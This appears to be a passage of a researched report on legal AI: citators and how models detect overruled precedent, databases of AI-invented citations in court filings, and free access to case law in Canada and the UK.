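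Researchers can study part of the question without a licence. They could take a large open collection, confirm that it contains the sources for a set of questions, and then hide 20, 40 and 60 percent of the documents while keeping the model and search the same. The results would show how quickly accuracy falls as coverage shrinks, and whether the model reports that a source is missing or answers from memory. Researchers could also hide documents by type, such as unpublished appeals, to imitate the gaps in real collections. These tests would measure the effect of losing access to the decisions themselves, but not the value of headnotes or citators.

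## Can an AI system know that a decision is still good law?

An AI system can often find out that a court has overruled a decision, because the later court usually names the case and says so. Establishing that no court has overruled it is much harder. Hicks notes that even the strongest models sometimes write briefs that rely on decisions courts have set aside. Citators exist to prevent this mistake. They are probably the hardest part of a licensed database to rebuild from open sources, and different citators' results conflict more than their advertising suggests.

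### How a citator is built

Building a citator requires the text of every later opinion, and software must first find the citations in it. *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* (Gao, 2025) describes how Free Law Project does this with its open-source program Eyecite. A judge may cite "Miranda v. Arizona, 384 U. S. 436" once and then write "the Miranda case" or just "id., at 508". Eyecite recognises all these forms and records where each one appears in the text.

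The software then links each citation to one decision in the collection. Many cases have similar names, and one case may have several publishers' numbers. For *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tried to retrieve the later decision in each of 329 pairs of cases from CourtListener and got the full text for 239. Some decisions were not in the collection, and some references were Lexis numbers that an open database cannot always match to a case. The software would miss an overruling in a decision that the collection lacks.

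Next, an editor or a language model reads the passage around the citation and classifies how the later court treated the earlier case. Demir and Canbaz sort the labels that commercial citators use into five groups. The counts come from their 239 pairs, some of which fit more than one group.

| Group | Typical labels | Usual effect on the earlier decision | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalidated | Overruled, reversed, abrogated | It no longer counts on the point concerned | 30 |
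| Criticised or questioned | Criticised, called into doubt | It still stands but is a riskier authority | 49 |
| Limited or distinguished | Distinguished, not followed | It covers fewer situations, or another court declines to apply it | 156 |
| Conflict noted | Disagreement recognised | Courts are divided on the point | 16 |
| Neutral | None | None; a citator had flagged it by mistake | 10 |

The label also depends on who wrote the passage. A dissenting judge may call a precedent worthless without changing its legal force, and a trial judge cannot overrule a court of appeals. Free Law Project therefore gives its model the type of opinion the passage comes from, whether a lead opinion, a concurrence or a dissent. Its classification also separates a case's direct history, such as a reversal on appeal, from what courts say about the case in other disputes.

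Finally, someone has to decide which point of law the later court affected. An opinion may settle half a dozen points, but most warning flags apply to the whole case.

### A case that is bad law on one point only

*Video Pipeline*, the 2003 Third Circuit case that Restrepo cited in *UpCodes*, shows the problem. Video Pipeline had made two-minute previews from Disney films and streamed them for video shops. The court rejected its fair use defence and upheld a preliminary injunction. It also accepted that a judge could presume irreparable harm once a copyright owner had shown it would probably win. In 2019, the Third Circuit held in *TD Bank v. Hill* that judges may no longer presume this, because of an intervening Supreme Court decision about injunctions, but it left the fair use ruling alone.

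Both points mattered in *UpCodes*, where ASTM wanted a preliminary injunction and UpCodes pleaded fair use. Restrepo could safely cite *Video Pipeline* for a point that *TD Bank* had not changed, but a lawyer who cited it to show that ASTM needed no proof of harm would have been relying on a rule that was no longer good law. Someone who saw a red flag on the whole case might drop a sound authority on fair use, while someone researching injunctions would be misled if there were no flag.

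Vanderbilt University Library's research guide warns that the negative treatment behind a citator's flag may concern a different issue from the researcher's, and that the only way to find out is to read the later cases. An AI system can do this if it is given the passages that led to the flag. Otherwise it can truthfully report the flag's colour, but not whether the decision is still good law on the researcher's issue.

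Filevine, a legal software company, released a citator in 2026 that starts from a passage instead. A lawyer highlights the sentence to be cited, and the software looks for later opinions that undercut it. In *Filevine Takes On Shepard’s and KeyCite*, Ambrogi (2026) reports asking whether a lawyer who checked one holding could miss a reversal on another. The product manager, John Rizner, said this was possible. Filevine's chief executive suggested highlighting the full opinion, but the company had not tested that. A lawyer who checked only the fair use passage of *Video Pipeline* could therefore miss *TD Bank*, which would matter if the same brief also relied on *Video Pipeline* for irreparable harm.

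### How often commercial citators are wrong

LexisNexis has advertised its citator, Shepard's, with the words "Shepardize® and be sure" (LLRX, *Is it a "Good" Case?*, 2019). The best-known test of that promise is a 2018 study in the *Law Library Journal* by Paul Hellyer, a law librarian. He took 73 decisions that the Ninth Circuit had published in January 1984 and collected 357 instances in which Shepard's, Westlaw's KeyCite or Bloomberg Law's BCite marked a later case as having treated one of those decisions negatively.

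Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite all reported negative treatment in only 53 of the 357 instances, or 15 percent. They agreed on the kind of negative treatment in 40, or 11 percent, according to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), which quotes the study. Hellyer also read the opinions himself and counted a failure when a citator missed a negative treatment, called it positive or neutral, or described it wrongly. Ambrogi gives the resulting failure rates as 33 percent for Shepard's, 38 percent for KeyCite and 72 percent for BCite.

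Hellyer studied only relationships that at least one citator had marked as negative and left out the far more numerous citations that nobody disputes, so these figures don't mean that Shepard's is wrong about a third of all cases. The sample also excludes any negative treatment that all three citators missed, so they may have overlooked more than he could count. Many of the disagreements were probably about mild treatments, since most of the pairs that Demir and Canbaz retrieved from his data involve a court that limited or distinguished a case. But Hellyer found serious errors in all three products.

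Some of the conflicts may reflect reasonable differences of opinion. Hellyer judged a number of relationships ambiguous, and Demir and Canbaz excluded those, so they started with 329 pairs instead of 357. In response to the objection, Hellyer said that the citators present their labels as facts and mark none as open to interpretation. Niedringhaus (2019), reviewing the study in *Is it a “Good” Case?*, notes that an error about one relationship can also lead to errors about others.

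The later comparisons come from companies that sell citators. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) covers the first 1,000 cases from a search on the admissibility of evidence that appeared in both databases. Shepard's put its most serious warning on 2.6 percent of them, and KeyCite put its own on 2.4 percent. LexisNexis presents this as near-identical performance, but it does not report whether the flags fell on the same cases. The warnings could differ on as few as two cases, if all 24 of KeyCite's red flags were among the 26 from Shepard's, or on as many as 50, if none were.

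Rizner checked one New York foreclosure decision, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*, for negative treatment in reported opinions. Westlaw listed 28 later cases and Lexis listed 13, with an overlap of about 41 percent, which fits 12 shared cases out of 29. Someone using only Lexis would therefore have missed 16 cases, and someone using only Westlaw would have missed one. One case picked by a competitor is weak evidence about the products in general, but the result matches the pattern Hellyer found.

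An AI system with access to a commercial citator should name the citator and the date, as in "KeyCite showed no negative treatment on 1 December 2026." Saying "This case is good law" would present one company's editorial judgment as fact.

### Free Law Project's open citator

Free Law Project is building a free citator in which language models do most of the reading that publishers pay lawyers to do. Its pilot tested whether a model could tell when one Supreme Court opinion overrules another. The team took 149 known overrulings from a list on Congress.gov and added randomly chosen opinions the Court had not overruled, for about 1,000 records in total. For each citation, the model read the six sentences before it and the six after. Its instructions defined "overruling", gave examples, and told it to reason step by step and rate its own confidence.

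The published scores come from that pilot, whose models are now long out of date. Gao reports that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than 90 percent of the overrulings (recall) while keeping its F1 score, an average of recall and precision, above 80 percent. Only Mistral Large exceeded 80 percent on precision, the share of warnings that are right. Together these results imply that between a fifth and a third of Claude's warnings were false.

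False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary case law, where overrulings are much rarer than in the pilot. Suppose a model has 90 percent recall and 75 percent precision on 1,000 citations that include 150 overrulings. It finds 135 of them and raises 45 false alarms among the other 850, a false-alarm rate of 5.3 percent. If only 100 citations in 100,000 are overrulings, then at the same rates the model finds 90 and raises about 5,300 false alarms, so fewer than 2 percent of its warnings are correct. A usable citator needs a far lower false-alarm rate or a second check on each warning.

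Other tests suggest that reading more of the opinion does not by itself solve the problem. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested models on 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases in which the later case expressly overruled the earlier one. Given the full text of the later opinion and asked which cases it had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73 percent of the time and GPT-5 71 percent. One model named only one of the two precedents overruled in *Payne v. Tennessee*. When given both case names and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" for 55 of the 236 pairs.

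Demir and Canbaz gave models only the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case. The best model chose the correct one of the five broad groups 79 percent of the time, but it missed 9 of the 30 treatments that invalidated a case. Current models are considerably stronger than these, so the old scores probably understate what an AI citator could do today. A developer still needs to measure an AI citator's accuracy before telling users to rely on it.

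Free Law Project's benchmark should help provide it. Two legal experts label each citation independently, and a third decides if they disagree (Gao, 2025, *Citator Expert Annotation Project*). By September 2025, close to 4,000 citations from nearly 100 Supreme Court cases had final labels, and work had begun on lower federal courts and state courts. The labels cover only negative treatment and include "Ambiguous" for citations on which the experts could not agree. The citator can also answer "Unverifiable" when its model has too little evidence. These two categories would let an AI system pass on doubts that Shepard's and KeyCite did not show in Hellyer's sample.

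More than 80 volunteers have contributed to the benchmark. Free Law Project planned to launch the citator in 2026, according to *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025), but in mid-November Hicks was still referring readers to a commercial citator "or ours once it's ready".

Filevine has built a commercial citator on CourtListener's opinions, using licensed material to fill in missing reporter citations and page numbers. A newcomer can therefore compete without West's headnotes, but it may still need editors. Legora, a Swedish legal AI company planning its own citator, is hiring a team of attorney-editors, according to Law360's *Legora Plans 'Full Ontology Of Law And AI-Native Citator'*.

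### Why similarity search cannot settle the question

An overruled opinion can match a question perfectly, so similarity search may rank it first. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) tested this on 122 pairs of Supreme Court decisions in which the later one overruled the earlier. The questions took the form "Is *Plessy v. Ferguson* still good law and controlling precedent?" A small vector-search model put the overruling opinion among its top five results only 17 percent of the time, because it scored the original opinion as a closer match.

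Ordinary keyword search succeeded 89 percent of the time, because an overruling opinion nearly always names the case it overrules. The wording of the question helped less. Bacellar checked 82 overruling passages and found that 88 percent contained words like "overrule" or "abrogate", but none contained "good law" or "controlling precedent".

Bacellar also gives a formal account of what the search should return. Write *d* ⇝ *d′* if document *d′* supersedes document *d*, directly or through a chain, and let *A* be the set of documents that look relevant. The system should add everything that supersedes a member of *A*, then discard whatever something else in the enlarged set supersedes:

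cl(*A*) = *A* ∪ {*d′* : *d* ⇝ *d′* for some *d* in *A*}

front(*S*) = {*d* in *S* : no *d′* in *S* has *d* ⇝ *d′*}

The target is front(cl(*A*)). If *A* contains only the 2017 ruling against Public.Resource.Org, cl adds the 2018 reversal and front then removes the 2017 ruling. Neither step uses similarity. A two-stage system that found the older case and then followed a stored link to the later one scored 93 percent, but Bacellar's data supplied the links, so that score measures only how often the search found the older case. In practice, somebody has to create the links by building a citator.

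The formula also treats each document as either entirely good law or not good law at all. It would discard all of *Video Pipeline*, including its sound ruling on fair use, unless the builder recorded ⇝ between individual holdings instead of whole opinions.

*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* identifies three kinds of information that similarity search loses. The first is structure. A clause of Brazil's constitution mentions "religious entities and temples of any cult", but the rule that governments may not tax them appears only in the words above it in the same article. The second is time, because successive versions of a provision use nearly the same words. The third is the chain of official acts that gives a text its present force. Brazil's constitutional guarantee of the presumption of innocence has kept the same wording since 1988, but rulings in 1991 and 2016 allowed imprisonment before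 a final judgment, and rulings in 2009 and 2019 did not. All four rulings concern the same words and the same issue, so the reason to prefer the last comes from the court's authority and the dates, which a similarity score does not measure.

The paper offers no measurements and deals mainly with legislation, but Bacellar's results support its argument as applied to case law. Similarity search may still be useful for finding conflicts between opinions that never cite each other, which a citator built only on citations will miss. Filevine uses it this way and says that in one company test its tool caught all 14 such conflicts, while Shepard's and KeyCite caught none. That result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 77 percent, and it does not measure false alarms. TechBuzz (2026) reports that for its early tests Filevine looked for cases in which a later court had confirmed the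 overruling. Where no court has done so, a model can flag a possible conflict, but whether the opinions really conflict is a legal question it cannot settle.

### Amended statutes

A decision can also lose its force when a legislature changes the law it interpreted. *Engel*, the case that Rizner looked up, held in 2021 that a lender could restart the time limit for suing by voluntarily dropping a foreclosure suit. New York's legislature ended that rule in December 2022. Software that has only court opinions can't detect such a change until a judge mentions it, which may take months. Filevine's collection had no statutes or regulations when Ambrogi wrote about it.

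It is hard to find the text of a statute in force on a given day because an amending act usually states only the new words and where they go, so someone has to apply each amendment in order. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment by Prior and colleagues in which language models produced exactly the right text for 50 percent of single amendments and 21 percent of chains of amendments. If a publisher or public body stores each dated version, the model does not have to reconstruct the text.

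The newest version of a law is often the wrong one to apply. Brazil added housing to its list of constitutional rights in 2000, so a system with only the current text will wrongly include that right when asked about the law in 1999. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) points out that a dispute may arise after an amendment and still fall under the old statute, because the date of the relevant events generally determines which version applies. Superseded building standards can remain binding for a similar reason. Some new provisions do apply to earlier events, however, so a system with only the dates cannot identify the right version.

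*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes. Without retrieval, they did badly on amendments made after their training ended. Web search helped inconsistently and biased the models towards newer provisions, even when an older one applied to the facts. The models did substantially better when the software first extracted the date of the facts and then hid every version not in force on that date. This method does not require a licensed citator, but it requires a collection with past versions and reliable dates.

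### What a system can report without a citator

A system without a citator can still search the docket and later opinions, starting with the courts that could overrule the decision. For *Video Pipeline*, those are the Supreme Court and the full Third Circuit. Opinions by Third Circuit panels come next, because a panel can recognise that a Supreme Court ruling has undermined an earlier precedent, as the *TD Bank* panel did.

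The answer should then list what the system read. If a search finds 60 later opinions that cite *Video Pipeline*, 15 of them from those two courts, the system could write: "CourtListener listed 60 later opinions citing this case on 1 December 2026. This system read the 15 from the Supreme Court and the Third Circuit. One of them, *TD Bank v. Hill* (2019), rejects the presumption of irreparable harm. None of the 15 rejects the ruling on fair use. The system did not read the other 45 or check for changes to the copyright statute."

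The system should give the date of the newest decision in the collection as well as the date of the search, because an index may lag behind the courts. The count should leave out any opinion that the system could list but not open. If a later case only criticises or distinguishes the decision, the system should quote the sentence that does so instead of choosing a label. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) found, in small exploratory samples, that models had particular trouble judging citations that involved criticised or distinguished cases. A lawyer can read the quoted sentence in a few seconds and decide whether it affects the point at issue.

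## Is lack of access to blame for false citations in court?

Lack of access is a poor explanation for most of the false citations that courts have found. Most of the filings with false citations cite at least one case that never existed, and a free search would usually have given reason to doubt that case. Lack of access may explain more of the errors in which a filing misdescribes a real case or relies on one that is no longer good law, but court records contain much less information about how those errors happen.

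### What Charlotin's database records

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting court decisions about AI errors in April 2025, after noticing how little data there was on them. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. He finds them through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details.

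*AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if it does more than mention AI in passing and the court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system had made up. It also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was only alleged, an exception Charlotin calls a judgment call. The court doesn't have to have imposed a penalty, and many of the decisions end with a warning.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October, when it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People without lawyers accounted for 885 of the American entries (59 percent) and lawyers for 587 (39 percent). American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Hicks puts the worldwide number involving lawyers above 800.

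Charlotin also labels the errors in each case, and one case can have several labels. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of 2,203 cases, or 42 percent, involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. One version of the list has 50 entries dated 4 to 17 November 2025. Of these, 39 involved invented material, 21 misdescribed a real source or document, 15 contained false quotations and 2 relied on repealed law.

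The database cannot be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. It also omits errors that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but did not write about. Even decisions that discuss the problem are hard to collect. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that in early June, Lexis had put a warning about unverifiable citations on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, while Charlotin listed 1,058 American cases. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) describes a separate British list that reached 100 cases in October, including suspected ones.

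Some entries may not involve AI. For 321 of the 587 American lawyer entries, the database lists the tool only as "Implied". Lawyers made citation mistakes before chatbots existed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) ran an AI checker on appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and it found more than ten citation errors that people had made.

### Lawyers who blamed their subscriptions

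In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of false citations, lawyers for a plaintiff suing an airline over a personal injury used ChatGPT to answer a motion to dismiss. They said their limited research subscription had made it difficult to find federal precedent. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, and when the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

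A limited subscription may explain why the lawyers turned to ChatGPT, but not why they kept defending cases they could not find. One of the fake cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was supposedly a 2018 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, whose opinions are free to read. Paid databases are not perfect protection either. Castel attached the fake opinion to his ruling as an exhibit, and according to UNC Law Library, both Westlaw and Lexis first included its full text and linked the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. Within days, both companies replaced the text with an image.

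Steven Feldman made the access argument at greater length in a trademark case that ended in default judgment against his client in February 2026. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Failla describes a brief in which 14 of about 60 cited cases did not exist. Feldman told a co-defendant's lawyer that he had used Casetext, a research service, until Thomson Reuters bought it and merged it into Westlaw, which he found too expensive. He therefore could not verify citations that existed only in Westlaw's format. He later told the court that not everyone has access to the "walled garden[s] of Westlaw or Lexis".

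Judge Failla accepted that this was technically true but called it a red herring. The case Feldman meant to cite in a later brief was a reported decision of New York's highest court, and he had already cited it correctly. He also knew of a bar association library with free access to Westlaw and Lexis, but said he hadn't had time to go. Failla concluded that AI had generated the false citations and that Feldman had failed to check them. His client lost the case because of these errors, which his subscription problem did not cause.

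### Invented cases

Westlaw and Lexis were expensive long before 2023, so their prices cannot explain why invented citations became common only after chatbots did. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of the model behind free ChatGPT. Error rates differed widely between versions, and changes in access to Westlaw did not cause those differences. The GPT-3.5 versions got around 25 percent of their citations wrong, either by inventing a case or attaching the wrong name to a real citation. The best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, got 1.2 percent wrong, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.6 percent wrong.

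Liu and colleagues predicted in June that the problem would not correct itself as models improved. It may be easing, judging by Charlotin's more recent figures of 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. The latest figures may still rise as he finds more decisions, and decisions come out some time after the filings they discuss. If the decline is real, some of it may be because assistants now search for cases instead of recalling them. That would be a benefit of access, though much of the material they search is free.

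Well-resourced people and organisations also cite invented cases in court. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points to false citations in filings by prominent law firms as late as April 2026. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor for England's Crown Prosecution Service cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer in a web search. Judges make similar mistakes. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), with figures updated to April 2026, cites a tracker that attributed 16 of 1,345 incidents to judges.

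A free lookup catches most invented cases, but it can also make real ones look false. Liu and colleagues built a test from real briefs with planted errors and gave AI checkers access to CourtListener and the web. All but the smallest model they tested found more than 80 percent of the nonexistent cases. But 132 of the genuine citations returned no result from CourtListener's lookup. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66 percent of these as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and confirmed another 40 citations through other searches. Poor access therefore makes a checker more likely to reject a real case than to accept a fake one, and a lawyer who can't find a case can leave it out.

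### Real cases that a filing misdescribes

A lawyer who cannot open a decision may misdescribe it because he relied on somebody else's account, as Feldman said he sometimes did. When he found an unreported case that had only a Westlaw citation, he looked for another opinion that cited it for the point he wanted. Failla objected that this shows only what another court thought the case said. She didn't find that this habit had produced his false citations, but it could easily lead a lawyer to describe a real case wrongly.

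An AI system may also cite the closest case it has when the right one is missing. Demir tested this with passages from American court opinions that cite a case and briefly state its holding. He removed each statement and asked models to pick it out from five similar ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate general model, was wrong 12 percent of the time. In a second version, he replaced the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions with a holding from another case and added "none of these" as a choice. On those questions, Gemini picked a wrong holding 38 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini 86 percent.

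These percentages show that a gap in a collection can lead a model to make a false statement about a real case. They don't predict how often briefs contain errors, because the test offers holdings chosen to be similar. The gap is only part of the cause, since a model could answer "none of these". Demir halved Gemini's wrong citations without giving it new documents, by accepting an answer only when a second kind of model, trained to estimate its own uncertainty, agreed.

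False citations also have causes unrelated to missing documents. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, notes that what AI invents often favours the person asking. A gap in a collection would not by itself make errors favour that person, though a lawyer who keeps only the helpful sentences could produce the same pattern.

The strongest evidence against blaming lack of access is a case involving a publisher's own tool. In *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided on 3 April 2026, a lawyer admitted that his office had used Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the briefs cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. The lawyer had left his staff to supervise the AI's work. Vaquill quotes the court's warning that the risk remains "even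 when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

The admission is good evidence that the office used CoCounsel, and the court blamed the errors on unverified AI output. Showing that each false quotation was there before anyone edited the draft would require a record of the tool's original answers. According to Demir, the person who wrote several filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in October, admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The evidence in *Fletcher v. Experian*, a Fifth Circuit decision from February, is weaker. The lawyer named Casetext and vLex among her sources, but the court did not determine which one had produced the errors. It fined her $2,500 and wrote that a more candid response would probably have reduced the penalty.

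Vaquill found that roughly 30 to 40 of the entries involving American lawyers name a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Lexis, while about 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model. These counts don't show which products are more reliable, because nobody knows how often lawyers use each one, and some lawyers may prefer to blame a professional tool. But the Sixth Circuit case shows that a firm can have a leading publisher's AI assistant and still misdescribe cases in its filings.

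Most misdescriptions also seem checkable without a subscription. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 found 83 percent of them and 95 percent of the altered quotations, but only 53 percent of the wrong page references. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the lack of official page numbers outside Westlaw and Lexis, and note that about a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Access clearly matters for that error, but a wrong page number rarely changes what a court believes the law is. The test used federal appeal briefs, so it may understate the difficulty of checking unreported trial-court orders.

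### Cases that are no longer good law

Access should matter most for outdated law, because the leading citators, which show whether a decision has been overruled, are commercial products. But Charlotin's data can hardly test this. The November 2025 sample has only two outdated-law entries, and both are labelled "Repealed Law", which suggests old legislation rather than overruled decisions.

Overruled cases may be rare in the database because citing one doesn't look like an AI error. A judge who finds that a cited case doesn't exist will immediately suspect a chatbot, but one who finds that a cited case was overruled in 2019 may assume that the lawyer did poor research, which happened often enough before AI. The judge's decision will enter the database only if it discusses AI.

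Tests outside court suggest that this error does occur. Hicks describes AI-written briefs, some of which relied on decisions that courts had set aside. The briefs came from a test in which models did part of their searching through CourtListener, which has no finished citator, so lack of access could have contributed.

### Comparing people with and without access

People without lawyers usually have no Westlaw or Lexis subscription, and they account for 59 percent of the American cases. Liu and colleagues see this as part of an access problem. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that one New York litigant made a similar argument to a judge. But the 59 percent share does not show that people without lawyers make errors more often than lawyers do. If each group had made 100,000 AI-assisted filings, the October counts would imply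 that courts caught errors in 0.6 percent of lawyers' filings and 0.9 percent of filings by people without lawyers. If people without lawyers had made only 10,000, their rate would be 8.9 percent.

The types of error offer a slightly better comparison. If lack of access caused most misdescriptions, they should appear more often in cases involving people without lawyers. In the November 2025 sample, they appear less often in those cases.

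| Error recorded in the case | Lawyers (19 cases) | People without lawyers (29 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented material | 16 | 22 |
| False quotation | 6 | 8 |
| Misdescribed source or document | 12 | 9 |
| Repealed law | 1 | 1 |

Misdescriptions appear in 63 percent of the lawyers' cases and 31 percent of the others. The sample is small, and lawyers' briefs may discuss more cases or get closer scrutiny from judges. So the figures don't show that lawyers misdescribe cases more often, but they also don't support the idea that a subscription prevents misdescriptions.

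Even a reliable difference between the two groups would not isolate the effect of access, because people without lawyers also lack legal training and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Comparing lawyers who have subscriptions with lawyers who don't would be more useful, but the database doesn't record subscriptions. When judges order a lawyer to explain a false citation, they could ask which legal research databases the lawyer had access to and whether anyone had tried to open the case.

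## Does public publication abroad open the law to machines?

In the United States, private companies control many of the citations and databases that legal AI depends on. Courts in Canada, the United Kingdom and France number their own decisions, and anyone can read a large share of them free online. But a retrieval system has to copy decisions in bulk and index them, which the terms of free access do not always allow.

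Neutral citations solve most of the citation problem. For example, 2026 BCSC 883 identifies a decision of the Supreme Court of British Columbia by year, court and number in that year's sequence. Canadian and British judges also number their paragraphs, so a lawyer can cite an exact passage from any copy without relying on a publisher's page numbers.

Sequential numbering can also reveal gaps. The British Columbia decision, number 883, dates from 13 May 2026, but the court posted it on 26 November, in the same week as decisions numbered around 2300. Anyone whose collection held numbers 882 and 884 over the summer could have seen that 883 was probably missing.

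### Canada's free database and its terms

Canada's law societies, which regulate lawyers, set up the nonprofit Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII) in 2001. A levy on every lawyer helps pay for it. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (Wallace and Rehaag, 2025) reports that CanLII holds more than 3 million documents and is the only free online source of many courts' decisions. Before CanLII, publishers had insisted that their high costs forced them to charge users about $200 an hour or more.

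CanLII's terms stop most developers from using the collection for retrieval. According to Scholars Portal's library guide *Canadian Legal Information Institute CanLII*, users need written consent for bulk or systematic downloading, whether they use software or hire people to do it by hand. But a federal order from the 1990s lets anyone reproduce federal court decisions without permission, if they take care that the copies are accurate and don't present them as official. A developer may therefore lack a convenient source for decisions they are allowed to copy.

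One reason for caution is privacy. In 2014, a Romanian website called Globe24h copied judgments from CanLII, opened them to search engines, and charged embarrassed people to take them down. Canada's privacy commissioner and Federal Court eventually intervened. CanLII and its software company, Lexum, gave another reason in 2021, when they wrote that they had never believed they had clear permission to redistribute decisions or to choose who should get them in bulk.

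Wallace and Rehaag, who run a rival open collection, think this explanation "rings hollow" because many courts already let technically skilled users download everything. They suspect CanLII is protecting its revenue. Their evidence is suggestive, since Lexum has used CanLII's documents to develop machine-learning tools and has sold its software to courts and governments. CanLII told Parliament in 2018 that several startups had abandoned the legal field for lack of data.

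### CanLII's lawsuit against Caseway

In November 2024, CanLII sued Caseway, a Vancouver startup whose chatbot finds and summarises Canadian decisions. BetaKit's *Online legal database CanLII sues Caseway AI for copyright infringement* reports the allegation that Caseway copied 3.5 million records, more than 120 gigabytes, in breach of CanLII's terms. CanLII said the copies had appeared on a computer with the same internet address as the one used to develop Caseway's product. It also claimed copyright in its additions, such as keywords, summaries and the structure of the case data.

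Caseway's chief executive, Alistair Vigier, replied that court documents are public records, that nobody at the company had accepted CanLII's terms, and that an internet address identifies a computer, not a company. He said Caseway used only the decisions, without CanLII's additions. Stephens, in *Copyright, AI and the Legal Profession (Who Blinked?)*, explains that Caseway claimed to have found the material in other public sources, which left CanLII to prove otherwise. Colin Lachance, a former president of CanLII, considered the lawsuit reasonable but had some sympathy for Caseway. He said there was no other way to get case law in bulk without a relationship with the courts.

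CanLII's copyright claim resembled West's claims over its versions of American opinions. Richard Gold, a law professor at McGill University, told BetaKit that CanLII would have to show "skill and judgment" in its additions, and that correcting errors would probably not be enough. But CanLII's claim for breach of terms, like Matthew Bender's contract claim against Jurisline, did not depend on copyright.

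No court decided either claim. *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI* (So, 2026) reports that the parties settled in March 2026 on confidential terms. Two months earlier, Vigier had told BetaKit that the litigation had made no progress since it began. The settlement gives other developers no precedent or licence, although Caseway calls it a path forward for AI development in BetaKit's *Online legal database CanLII and AI startup Caseway settle copyright dispute*.

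The secrecy has already led to a doubtful AI answer. When Stephens asked Google's AI mode about the case, the answer was that Caseway had agreed to respect CanLII's terms and stop unauthorised automated extraction. He found nothing to support this. An AI system relying on the public record can truthfully report that the parties settled, but not what either side promised.

### What Canadian developers can use instead

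Wallace and Rehaag's project, Access to Algorithmic Justice (A2AJ), offers free bulk downloads, an interface for software and a connector for AI assistants, none of which requires registration. In 2025, Wallace and Rehaag counted 116,734 decisions in it, about 4 percent of the number of documents on CanLII. A2AJ complies with CanLII's terms, so it lacks decisions from courts that publish only there or through commercial publishers, such as Ontario's Superior Court.

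The 4 percent is unevenly spread. A2AJ has Supreme Court of Canada decisions going back to 1877, but in 2025 it had none from Ontario's Landlord and Tenant Board. An assistant connected to it could say something useful after an empty search for a Supreme Court ruling, but very little after an empty search about an eviction in Toronto. Some of the courts that supply A2AJ also forbid commercial use, so a company with paying customers would have to leave out those courts' decisions.

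In Quebec, a court ruling supports developers' access to decisions, but they can still be refused bulk copies. In 2000, the province's Court of Appeal held that everyone has a right to the full text of all Quebec decisions. It ordered SOQUIJ, the public body that collects them, to supply a commercial publisher. SOQUIJ now runs a free website for readers. But when A2AJ, a free university project, asked for the database, SOQUIJ answered that bulk access was only for CanLII, a legal library service called CAIJ, and the services of the two largest commercial publishers, Westlaw and Quicklaw (owned by LexisNexis).

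### The United Kingdom's Find Case Law

Until 2022, the main free source of British judgments was the British and Irish Legal Information Institute (BAILII), a charity. *How Public is Public Law* examined 5,408 judgments issued between 2015 and 2020 by the Administrative Court, which hears challenges to government decisions. Local Government Lawyer's *Just over half of judicial review judgments are available to the public* reports that only 55 percent were on BAILII and that the researchers presumed the rest were available only to subscribers.

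In April 2022, the National Archives opened Find Case Law, which receives new judgments directly from the courts. Magrath and Beresford (2023), in *Publication of listed judgments*, checked what share of the judgments listed for delivery appeared there. Local Government Lawyer gives their first-year results as just under 80 percent overall, 97 percent for the Court of Appeal's Civil Division and 85 percent for the Administrative Court in London. The rates may well have changed since, but they show a large improvement on BAILII for one of the courts where free access had been worst.

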